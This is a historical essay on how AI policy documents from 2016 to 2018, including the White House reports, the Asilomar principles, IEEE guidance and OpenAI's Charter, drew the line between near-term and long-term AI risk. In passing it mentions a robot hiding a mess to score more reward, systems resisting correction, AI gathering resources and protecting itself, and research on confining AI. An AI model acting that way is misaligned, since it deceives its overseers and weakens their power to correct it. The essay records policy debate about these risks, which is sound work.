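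Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens. He thought this approach was useful at present but would be wrong for a superintelligent machine, which might find clever ways around its designers' constraints. He thought researchers would need a theory of how such a machine would behave before running it, even in a test. They would also need the habits of computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

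If Critch was right, present work would still train engineers and give regulators experience, but some essential research would not get done. The council's advice would then depend heavily on its promise, mentioned only briefly, to fund research on longer-term problems.

### Two meanings of "long-term"

The Strategic Plan's first strategy is to "make long-term investments in AI research". Here "long-term" refers to how long research takes to produce benefits, which could be "5 years, 10 years, or more". Companies tend to neglect such research because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefits, so the council wanted the government to pay for it. The category includes work on better hardware and language processing, which has little to do with superintelligence.

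The other meaning appears under the fourth strategy, on safety and security, in a passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It refers to risks from systems that do not yet exist. The passage is two sentences long. It begins with the possibility that AI systems may eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement, and calls for research with four aims:

- Self-monitoring would check whether a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals.
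- Confinement would keep a system from getting out while people were still evaluating it.
- Value learning would let a system infer what its users want.
- The last aim is a set of values that a system provably could not change when it modified itself.

All four aims resemble topics in the long-term half of the 2015 list. Confinement, for example, corresponds to the list's "containers", and the demand for a proof raises the Gödel obstacle again. The council did not mention that obstacle or discuss whether such a proof is possible. It also set no budget for the aims, because the plan let each agency choose its own projects.

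A passage on general AI under the first strategy combines both meanings of "long-term". Most researchers thought general AI was decades away, so the council concluded that achieving it would require "a long-term, sustained research effort" and listed it among the research the government should fund. In the companion report, the council cited the same timeline as a reason to give the risks little attention. Both conclusions could be right, since slow research needs sustained funding and distant dangers allow some delay. But a government that funds work on general AI has more reason than most to examine what would happen if that work succeeded.

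### What officials took from earlier documents

The two October reports cite most of the earlier documents in this history, though often for purposes their writers did not intend.

| Earlier work | White House report | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | *Preparing for the Future* | An attempt by experts to predict the future of AI |
| Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | *Preparing for the Future* | Another such attempt |
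| Research priorities document, 2015 | Strategic Plan | A quotation about ethics; background on safety research |
| "Rise of Concerns About AI", 2015 | Strategic Plan | Background on safety research |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | Both | A long quotation in *Preparing for the Future*; background in the plan |
| First AI100 report, 2016 | Both | The history of AI and its expected uses |

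The entries for the 2009 panel and the Puerto Rico conference are a little misleading. Both meetings included forecasting, but their organisers also wanted to discuss what researchers should do about the dangers.

The quotation from the 2015 list concerns the need to decide what good behaviour means "in each application domain", a question about ordinary products. The council also cited the list as general background on safety research, alongside "Concrete Problems" and a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk", so officials had evidently come across the more alarming literature too.

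"Concrete Problems" received the most attention. Dario Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop, and *Preparing for the Future* reproduces the paper's descriptions of all five problems. The council then summed them up as the problem of giving machines common sense. That summary fits the robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but it fits reward hacking less well. A robot may understand exactly what its owner wanted and still score more points by hiding a mess, and better common sense might even help it do so. The summary made the paper easier for officials to understand, but it left out the warning that a more capable system with the wrong objective can do more harm.

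The 2016 plan outlasted the Obama administration. The Trump administration's update, the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), credited AI's benefits largely to "decades of long-term Federal investments", using "long-term" to describe funding. MeriTalk (2019), a news site on government technology, reported that the update "largely maintains" the 2016 plan and its focus areas while adding more partnership with industry. Safety therefore remained a federal research priority, although the heading was broad enough that it could cover both faulty cars and self-improving machines.

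CSET was advising officials on the next update, which the White House published in 2023. CSET's warning about "general purpose" and "human-like" AI echoes the headings of two research topics from 2016, which suggests that the government still aimed to build more general systems.

### Approval and dissent

MIRI called the main report, which included a page on superintelligence, "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable", although the council had advised officials not to let concerns like MIRI's drive policy. MIRI singled out the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

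AAAI commented on superintelligence in 2016, before the reports came out. It responded to the research plan in 2018, when officials asked for advice on the first update. In its reply, included in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), the society called the plan "a significant document" and asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering. It also repeated, almost word for word, its 2016 passage saying that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and still called Bostrom's 2014 book "recent".

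The society's president and past president drafted the reply with a committee, and it cites no survey. The council did use a survey, in which most respondents expected general AI to surpass human intelligence eventually. Researchers could expect this and still doubt Bostrom's account of how it would happen, so the two statements may be compatible. But the repeated passage is weak evidence of what researchers thought in 2018.

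The sharpest dissent came from Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. The council had written that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the right comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public, but he offered no evidence.

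He expected AI to eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. Wealthy owners could then buy more intelligence and use it to become wealthier, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important political discussions. He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. The council had recommended transparency mainly for systems that state and local governments buy with federal money.

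Hibbard accepted that publishing how AI systems work could help people build dangerous ones. He argued that the government should therefore search the world for powerful AI systems, as it already did for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such a search would be hard to justify if AI were comparable to the smartphone, and it would need years of preparation if Hibbard was right. This is a serious objection to the claim that policy should be almost the same either way.

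The 20-year period in the officials' cover letter ends in October 2036. But in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

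## Why did the Asilomar principles place five items under "longer-term issues"?

Three months after the White House advised officials to give superintelligence little weight, researchers, company executives and scholars agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI principles. The last five, one of which mentions superintelligence, are grouped under "Longer-term Issues". The other 18 are grouped by subject, under "Research Issues" and "Ethics and Values", so the list has no short-term heading.

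### How the organisers made the list

The Future of Life Institute held the conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Researchers with grants from the institute first discussed their progress for two days, and the main conference followed for two and a half days.

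The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers tried to find out whether people working on AI had a shared vision for it. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed opinions about how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps that they could turn into principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list substantially. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added new principles and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked everybody about every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

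Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, called the list "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017). He named those from Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE. The AI100 panel at Stanford had left general AI out, and the White House had given it little space, so the five longer-term principles probably came more from the institute's own circle than from either of these sources.

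Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) is a blogger's account of one lunch session where groups discussed the principles. His table, led by a Harvard philosophy professor, worked through them calmly, but he heard that others "did everything short of come to blows". He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes".

A 90 per cent threshold is demanding for a single principle, but it guarantees less agreement on the whole list. If a different tenth of the attendees rejected each of the five longer-term principles, only half supported all five. With ten principles rejected this way, nobody would have supported the whole list. Objections probably overlapped a good deal, but it's impossible to tell how much from the organisers' figure.

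It also describes only the people invited to the conference. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the event, puts attendance at over 1,000. Gizmodo Australia wrote of "dozens of experts", which fits better with a debate over lunch.

### The five principles

Under principle 19, "Capability Caution", people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on those limits. The AI100 panel had made such an assumption four months earlier, when it wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible.

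Signatories had different reasons for accepting this principle. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who compared AI safety to cryptography, where specialists plan for the worst case. Guruduth Banavar of IBM hoped for AI's benefits, so he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Conn took the principle to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits. That goes further than the text, since people can decline to guess where a limit lies without assuming there is none.

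Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19 but said it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. The principle doesn't strictly imply this, because it contains no date. But Weld had some reason to be suspicious, because the principle mainly introduces the next four, which readers could largely ignore if AI were certain to stop short of human ability.

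Principle 20, "Importance", describes advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" that deserves proportionate care and resources. In *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, raises a common criticism that the same could be true of any technology that transforms society, including the steam engine and fire. Others thought the word "advanced" was too narrow. Kay Firth-Butterfield expected profound change before AI could be called advanced. Bart Selman pointed out that a self-driving car does not know what driving is, and that people are in danger because they overestimate how smart such machines are. He expected this particular risk to go away as the machines improved.

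Principle 21, "Risks", is the one that names catastrophic and existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. It requires planning and precautions "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and Lin worried that very large harms would "break the math" even when their probability was tiny. His example was a danger to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or one in 100 million.

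Whether the calculation breaks down depends on whom it counts. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so if Lin's danger would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 75, fewer than died on American roads on an average day. Suppose the calculation also includes a hundred trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, a made-up figure. The expected loss is then a million lives, and the same remote danger would count as an emergency. The principle doesn't specify whether to count future people, so two signatories could agree on every fact and still disagree about what was commensurate.

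Nate Soares of MIRI objected for a different reason. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) quotes him as saying that attention to a risk should depend on how useful the attention is likely to be, because people can sometimes do more about a smaller risk than a larger one. The insurance argument of 2015 also failed to consider this usefulness. Soares proposed a version with "more teeth", which described the development of machines that learn and plan as well as people as a source of "enormous global accident risks" if people mishandled it. Fewer people might have signed that version. Weld was uneasy even with the milder text, because he thought it implied that AI had a significant probability of threatening humanity's survival.

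Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", is the most specific of the five. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. This combines I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with the idea of machines that copy themselves. The principle is one of three that use the word "must", while most of the 23 use "should".

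In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate of how much of its research and development its own models led. The wording of principle 22 leaves open whether a general model that does such research counts as "designed to" improve itself, so it is unclear whether the principle covers this use.

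Principle 23, "Common Good", would allow people to develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of everyone rather than one state or organisation. Lin thought it was perhaps the most ambitious principle, because somebody would have to decide whose ethics to follow. The principle sets conditions on building superintelligence but doesn't address whether anyone should build it. The institute later took a harder position. Its page for the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) links to a September 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

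### Powerful AI under the other headings

Four principles elsewhere in the list also bear on very capable AI, though none of them is among the longer-term issues.

| Principle | Heading | AI systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Race avoidance | Research issues | Any |
| 10. Value alignment | Ethics and values | "Highly autonomous" systems |
| 16. Human control | Ethics and values | Any |
| 17. Non-subversion | Ethics and values | "Highly advanced" systems |
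| 19. Capability caution | Longer-term issues | Future AI |
| 20. Importance | Longer-term issues | "Advanced AI" |
| 21. Risks | Longer-term issues | Any, especially those that pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Longer-term issues | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves |
| 23. Common good | Longer-term issues | Superintelligence |

Under principle 5, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. At the conference, political scientists and lawyers discussed a race in which two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a decisive advantage. Both teams would probably skip the safety tests. But rival makers of self-driving cars could also be tempted to skip them.

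The Asilomar principles listed value alignment, principle 10, under "Ethics and Values" with human dignity, privacy and shared prosperity, whereas the 2015 list had put it in the long-term half. Francesca Rossi of IBM said it was the principle closest to her heart. She wanted to extend it to systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to them, a kind of software doctors already used.

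Under Principle 16, people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Bostrom's readers had worried about this question of who is in charge, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre illustrated it to Gizmodo Australia with Google Maps. He had sat for an hour in traffic completely stopped by a mudslide, while the program kept showing a trip time of 48 minutes. Eventually he ignored it and drove home another way.

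Under principle 17, "Non-subversion", people who control highly advanced AI should use that power to improve the social and civic processes a healthy society depends on. If the principles were grouped only by how capable the AI is, this one would belong with principle 20 under "longer-term issues".

### What did the five have in common?

AI capability explains the heading better than dates do, but it doesn't account for principle 17, or for principle 21, which covers the risks of any AI system. None of the five principles has a date, and the organisers expected a major change "over unknown timescales", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

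The organisers' account of the drafting does not explain the headings, so any criterion is a guess. Plausibly, the five items were grouped because they depend on a premise that the attendees disputed, that machines could someday outperform people at most mental work. Someone certain that this will never happen could still support value alignment for the sake of medical software, human control because of Google Maps, and non-subversion because political campaigns were already using large amounts of data to influence voters. But that person would find a principle about superintelligence pointless and would have to reject principle 19.

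Principle 21 fits the "longer-term issues" heading least clearly, because a reader could accept it as a sensible rule about ordinary risks. Only its phrase about catastrophic and existential risks connects it with the other four principles. Most of the people Conn interviewed still took it to be about the longer term, perhaps because of the heading.

If this guess is right, the organisers used the label "longer-term" for issues on which people disagreed about what AI could become. That was tactful, because a heading such as "Disputed Issues" would have drawn attention to the disagreement in a document meant to show consensus. But the label also made the five principles look less urgent than the rest, although rules for self-improving machines would be of little use unless people agreed on them before anyone built such a machine.

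Weld argued that the immediate risk from an AI system depends less on its intelligence than on its autonomy, its power to act and the limits on its behaviour. In 2012 an automated trading system at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a human champion at Go, was far more intelligent and had hurt nobody. Principle 10 partly reflects Weld's view, since it applies to "highly autonomous" systems, however intelligent they are.

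### Signatures and a resolution

The list attracted signatures quickly. CSER, whose researchers included some who had helped develop it, counted more than 1,500 by the end of January 2017. Gizmodo Australia soon reported nearly 2,300, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers, and the institute's page now shows 5,720. The 2015 open letter attracted more signatures, but it was much more general than this list, which mentions existential risk and superintelligence.

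MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) noted that its staff and a number of top AI researchers had signed the Asilomar principles. Banavar and Rossi of IBM also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio. This was a considerable change for a subject that many researchers had found embarrassing. Slate Star Codex called the conference a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

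The programme helped by putting an afternoon on superintelligence between sessions on subjects such as weapons, biased algorithms and jobs. The blogger joked that sceptics could attend for the other topics and say they had only happened to be nearby when Elon Musk spoke. Signatories had a similar excuse, since 18 of the 23 principles did not require them to take superintelligence seriously. The blogger also suspected that the conference had created a belief in consensus that was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed", and Weld's reservations support that suspicion. A signature showed that someone accepted the text, but gave little indication of how much the last five principles mattered to them.

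In 2018 both houses of the California legislature adopted a resolution supporting all 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values for AI development and policy, with no votes against. More than 60 members of the Assembly co-authored it. These figures come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), which analyzes a nearly identical resolution that a member introduced five years later. The text of the second resolution, on the legislative website LegiScan, keeps the heading "Longer-Term Issues".

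Neither resolution bound anyone to do anything, which may explain the lack of opposition. The committee's analysis also suggests that the last five principles drew little attention. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The analysis reprints principle 21, which names existential risks, but acknowledges a page later that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement.

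### Vague wording and no enforcement

Much of the vagueness probably came from the selection method, which favored mild wording because people could choose between versions and nine in ten had to agree. Aguirre defended the vagueness as a strength at such an early stage. He hoped people would interpret the goal of "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools at all.

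Blue and Hogan reply that vague principles leave the important decisions to whoever applies them. They note, for example, that principle 14 promises to benefit as many people as possible without explaining how to do so in an unequal world. Lin noticed a similar gap at the conference, where people talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were. He thought a machine that perfectly followed the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

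The list also had no means of enforcing or updating the principles. According to Blue and Hogan, the recommendations for containing experiments that biologists made at Asilomar in 1975 became, within a year, guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health. Laboratories that wanted this funding had a reason to comply, whereas an AI company that broke the 2017 principles risked only its reputation.

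Lin thought reputation could still have some influence. He told Gizmodo Australia that the United States had never signed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines but had "so far" followed it to avoid condemnation. By April 2017 he was more pessimistic, and told Conn that people would be "in for a rough ride" if norms were their main defence.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted principle 20 and complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI or managing it with the care it deserved. Six years after Asilomar, the institute was applying a "longer-term" principle to the next model that companies would train.

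### Why Hibbard would not sign

Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the White House for underestimating AI, agreed with principles 19 and 20 but refused to sign the list. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he objected that the list required explanations only when a system had caused harm or taken part in a judicial decision. He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to notice, in which case the public might never learn of the harm.

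As in 2016, Hibbard wanted the public to know the purpose and workings of every advanced system, and he used other principles to show why. Principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate, but not over what AI systems then do with it. Advertisers already paid for free internet services, and he imagined them also paying for talking machines that were people's constant companions and taught children to speak. Such machines could shape opinions without anyone realising it. Principles 14 and 15 call for shared benefits, but he thought companies could claim to satisfy them while workers who had lost their jobs lived on subsistence payments and the owners of AI became enormously rich.

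Hibbard had already conceded that such openness could help people build dangerous systems. He now argued that algorithms matter less than data, and quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that better algorithms give a competitor a lead of only a year or so. The government search Hibbard had proposed in 2016 could find secret projects by their heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity. His argument about algorithms is reasonable for most commercial software but weaker for the machines in principle 22, because a year's lead could be decisive if a system improved itself rapidly.

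None of the five longer-term principles mentions transparency, although they cover the systems that would be hardest for the public to understand. Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar, wrote that he could have argued for a strong transparency principle there. He would have had to persuade 90% of the attendees, some of whom worked for companies competing to build the systems he wanted to make transparent.

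## Which documents of 2017 and 2018 kept, moved or dropped the line?

In January 2017 the Asilomar organisers put five principles under "Longer-term Issues" without giving any of them a date. Five other documents from the same period all differed in whether they set general AI apart and on what grounds. They came from a society of engineers, a group of AI and security researchers, the AI laboratory OpenAI, the House of Lords and a scholar of international politics at Oxford.

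### A chapter of its own

The engineering society IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment a month before the Asilomar conference. More than a hundred specialists drafted it at IEEE's request as ethical guidance for people who build AI. It has eight sections, each written by a separate committee. The fourth covers general AI and superintelligence and fills seven of the 80 pages that the committees wrote.

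The fourth section gives no dates. The committee that wrote it tied danger to capability, saying that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system can do more without supervision and works in more varied settings. The committee took its first examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", then turned directly to Bostrom's argument that capable systems will gather resources and protect themselves. Amodei and colleagues had deliberately left such scenarios out of "Concrete Problems".

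The committee's reason for starting early was that safety may be hard to add to a finished system. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers saved memory by marking the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This made it easy for programs to write past the space reserved for the text, and attackers were still exploiting the weakness decades later. The example is a good argument for thinking about safety while designing a system, but a weaker one for starting before anyone knows what the system will look like, because the designers of C knew what they were building.

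IEEE also recommended that organisations set up review boards and agree in advance on what would prompt a special review. It gave the examples of a system performing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. A laboratory can watch for such events without predicting when general AI will arrive.

The section ends with a norm from Bostrom's 2014 book that is nearly identical to the last Asilomar principle, on superintelligence and the common good.

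The society published a second version a year later. IEEE's overview placed general AI under "Future Technology Concerns", with autonomous weapons, mixed reality and affective computing, which deals with machines and emotion. The overview also called general AI "alleged" and attributed the claim that danger grows with capability to "some theories".

The new heading fits its contents poorly, because people were already campaigning against autonomous weapons and the overview mentions that some systems on the market had rudimentary synthetic emotions. The four subjects may have had more in common as sources of alarm. When the second version came out, Inverse quoted the head of IEEE's standards association as hoping to "overcome current sensationalism and fears". Words such as "alleged" would help do that, though IEEE did not explain them.

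The full chapter changed less than the overview. In the outline that Explore AI Ethics (2017) published, the chapter's title does not include "alleged", and its first issue is still that danger grows with capability. The "future" group also changed. The later first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* moves affective computing out of that group and into its own chapter, between well-being and personal data.

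### Five years of deliberate harm

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. It covered only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were "plausible in the next 5 years".

Fraudulent email is one of their examples. A criminal can send the same crude message to a million people, or study one person and write a message they will believe. The second method works better but takes far more labour. Software that did this work would let criminals send convincing messages in large numbers.

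The report is also limited to deliberate attacks, so it leaves out mass unemployment, companies that neglect safety to beat their rivals, and conflicts that escalate out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. Brundage and colleagues called these threats "real, important, and urgent", and some of them could have arisen within five years. "Concrete Problems" had already covered unintended harm, and Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both documents.

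Many of the writers were better known for their interest in the distant future. Eleven of the 26 worked at Bostrom's institute or at CSER in Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute partly funded the project. But two came from the security company Endgame, two from a defence think tank and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. The project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, where AI safety researchers met specialists in cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism.

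The five-year limit suited this mix of people because it gave the specialists a subject on which they knew at least as much as the AI researchers. A specialist in malicious software can judge whether a program might soon write convincing emails, but has no special knowledge of superintelligence. The limit alone can't explain why the specialists took part, since they had attended the workshop a year before the report appeared.

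Brundage and colleagues sometimes looked beyond their five-year limit. One chapter covers the "medium-term", more than five years ahead, when attackers and defenders would both use AI widely but would still need people. The conclusion goes further and discusses hypothetical, highly capable systems with a "just add your own goals" property. People could give such systems dangerous new goals by hacking them or by building their own from scratch. Brundage and colleagues wanted preparation for this to start immediately. In 2015, Russell and colleagues had argued for an early start because a very capable machine might have the wrong goals by mistake, whereas Brundage and colleagues worried that somebody might give it the wrong goals on purpose.

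### A long-term promise with a two-year trigger

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a section called "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to persuading other developers to use that research.

In the same section, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared a race in which nobody had time for precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

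"Long-term" in the Charter doesn't indicate how far off AGI is. The Charter calls the timeline uncertain, and its promise takes effect only when AGI may be less than two years away.

The threshold is also fairly high. If a rival had the same chance of success each year, that chance would have to exceed about 29 per cent, because the chance of failing in both years would then be 0.71 × 0.71, or roughly one half. A 25 per cent chance each year would give only a 44 per cent chance over two years, and OpenAI could go on competing. Someone would also have to estimate these chances, and rivals in a race have good reasons to hide their progress. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

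In another section, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what happened, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This view is reasonable, but it makes such a race more likely, because every safety-minded laboratory that acts on it adds another competitor.

The promise was still more specific than anything in the Asilomar principles, where developers were merely asked to avoid racing, because it named an organisation, an action and a possible trigger. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told TNW (2018) that there had been little precedent for an organisation trying to make the "long term impact of these technologies go well".

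The Charter is about AGI and the misuse report is mostly about the next five years, but both treat risk as a factor in deciding what to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. OpenAI, where three of them worked, expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. For a laboratory deciding whether to release a program, it made little difference if the concern was short-term or long-term.

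OpenAI later changed its emphasis. According to Index.vn (2026), the principles it published in April 2026 mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, and reverse OpenAI's position on competition. OpenAI wrote that society needs to deal with "each successive level of AI capability", which leaves no obvious point where the long term begins.

### What legislators were asked to consider

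In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a committee on AI. Its report, *AI in the UK*, gives the committee's remit as "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". The remit doesn't specify a time frame or a kind of AI. The committee could have considered the loss of human control as one of the "social implications", but the remit didn't require it to.

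The committee reported in April 2018 and put the economy first. Its summary, on the AI Standards Hub's *AI in the UK* page, begins with Britain's chances of being among the leaders in AI "during the twenty first century". The committee was looking much further ahead than five years, but at an opportunity. Similarly, American officials in 2016 had used "long-term" mainly for research that would take years to produce results.

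Data and corporate power were among the nearer-term problems. Verdict, a technology news site, connects the report's chapter on data with Amazon, which has more than 300 million active customers and uses their habits to improve its recommendations. It quotes Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology, on the resulting "unprecedented concentration of wealth and power in a small number of corporations". The UK government published its reply to the committee, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 28 June.

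That April, Jack Clark of OpenAI, who co-wrote the misuse report, spoke to a US House subcommittee about similar subjects. Clark (2018) said he would concentrate on ethics, the workforce, and measuring and forecasting AI, and presented all three as ways to keep the United States competitive. OpenAI had made AGI the centre of its Charter that same month. The two agendas are compatible, since better forecasts would also help people prepare for AGI, but OpenAI evidently thought legislators needed a different introduction to the subject.

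### Extreme risks instead of distant ones

The last of the five documents, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), is a long list of questions for researchers in politics, economics and law. Allan Dafoe, who led a centre on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, published it in August 2018. He selected risks mainly by how bad they could be, which is the most original criterion of the five.

He said he made this choice because his readers were scholars, officials and philanthropists already concerned with "extreme stakes". He thought people often had to anticipate extreme risks earlier than other risks, and that markets were less likely to deal with them. He did not claim that extreme risks were likely, or even the most important.

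Dafoe described four possible catastrophes:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove.
- AI could lead great powers into war, for example by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values.
- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to keep up.

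Only the third explicitly requires machines with broadly superhuman abilities. Dafoe had made the same point in a talk at Stanford in January 2018, where he argued that "existing and soon-to-exist capabilities" already posed extreme challenges, according to CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018). Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, report his view that these challenges could arise even if AI technology stopped improving and people only added more data, sensors and computing power.

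In slides for machine learning researchers, Dafoe separated "Near-term Governance Challenges", such as fair hiring software and safe vehicles, from "Some Extreme Challenges from Near-Term AI", a list that begins with mass job losses. The 2015 list had put jobs first among its short-term topics, but by Dafoe's criterion, large enough job losses belong in the same category as nuclear war. His extreme risks also include markets dominated by a few firms, which had worried the Lords' witnesses.

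Dafoe still discusses dates in the agenda, but mainly as a reason to hurry. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI would beat people at all tasks within ten years, and about a 25 per cent chance within twenty. He warns that the respondents were not expert forecasters, but a one-in-four chance is still hard to reconcile with the White House's 2016 judgement that machines were "very unlikely" to match people within 20 years. He also asks readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading laboratory concludes it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion or hacking with another 6 to 24 months of work.

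He argued that work on long-term governance should start immediately because governments and companies may find it easier to agree on principles while the stakes are low. They may also cooperate more readily if they can see that the eventual arrangement would suit them.

Selecting problems by extremity gives researchers no reason to study a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, which can harm many people without threatening a catastrophe. Researchers also have to judge how bad a problem could become before they have studied it, which may be as hard as guessing when it will arrive.

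### Was the line hardening?

| Document | What decides where the line falls | Horizon in the text | Use to its writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, 2016 and 2017 | Capability; the 2017 overview adds "future" | No date | Kept a disputed subject in one chapter |
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Intention and date | Five years, with a look beyond | Gave AI and security researchers a common subject |
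| OpenAI, April 2018 | Whether the system is AGI | No date for AGI; two years for the promise | Turned a general worry into a commitment |
| House of Lords, April 2018 | The kind of effect: economic, ethical or social | The century, for Britain's prospects | Tied AI to the ordinary business of government |
| Dafoe, August 2018 | How bad the outcome could be | From one year to the rest of the century | Addressed readers who already cared about extreme risks |

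On balance, the line between short-term and long-term research was becoming less strict by the end of 2018. Only Brundage and colleagues used a fixed number of years to decide what to include, and they went past that limit twice. Dafoe largely replaced the date with a different test. The main evidence that the line was becoming stricter is that IEEE's second version added a time label that wasn't in the first, and that OpenAI chose "long-term" as the name for AGI safety. Five documents are a small sample, and several people worked on more than one of them.

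Dafoe's work is a reason not to read too much into any single label. He helped to write the misuse report, with its five-year limit, and in the same year published an agenda organised around extreme risks. He also co-wrote Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which treats "long-term AI policy" as a separate subject with its own requirements. He and his colleagues probably chose a different line for each group of readers, since he is unlikely to have changed his mind three times in a year.

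## What did critics say about the line, and how were they answered?

Most people who divided AI risks into near-term and long-term wanted readers on both sides to take the whole subject seriously. Some critics said the long-term side drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Others thought nobody could yet do useful work on long-term risks. A few objected to the line itself, because it sorted researchers with good reasons to cooperate into rival camps.

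### The distraction objection

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known case that worrying about long-term AI risk was a distraction. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an article for the New York Times, she wrote that warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She argued that this "hand-wringing" drew attention away from the sexism and racism already getting into the software that companies used to classify people and choose which adverts to show them.

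In a passage reproduced by the blog Boing Boing, Crawford added that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". She said that perhaps the biggest threat to them was a machine at the top of the food chain, while people who already faced discrimination had nearer threats to deal with. This criticism is more relevant to priorities than to whether the men were right, because people who decide what to fund may overlook dangers that are unlikely to reach them. A danger can still be real even if mostly rich people worry about it.

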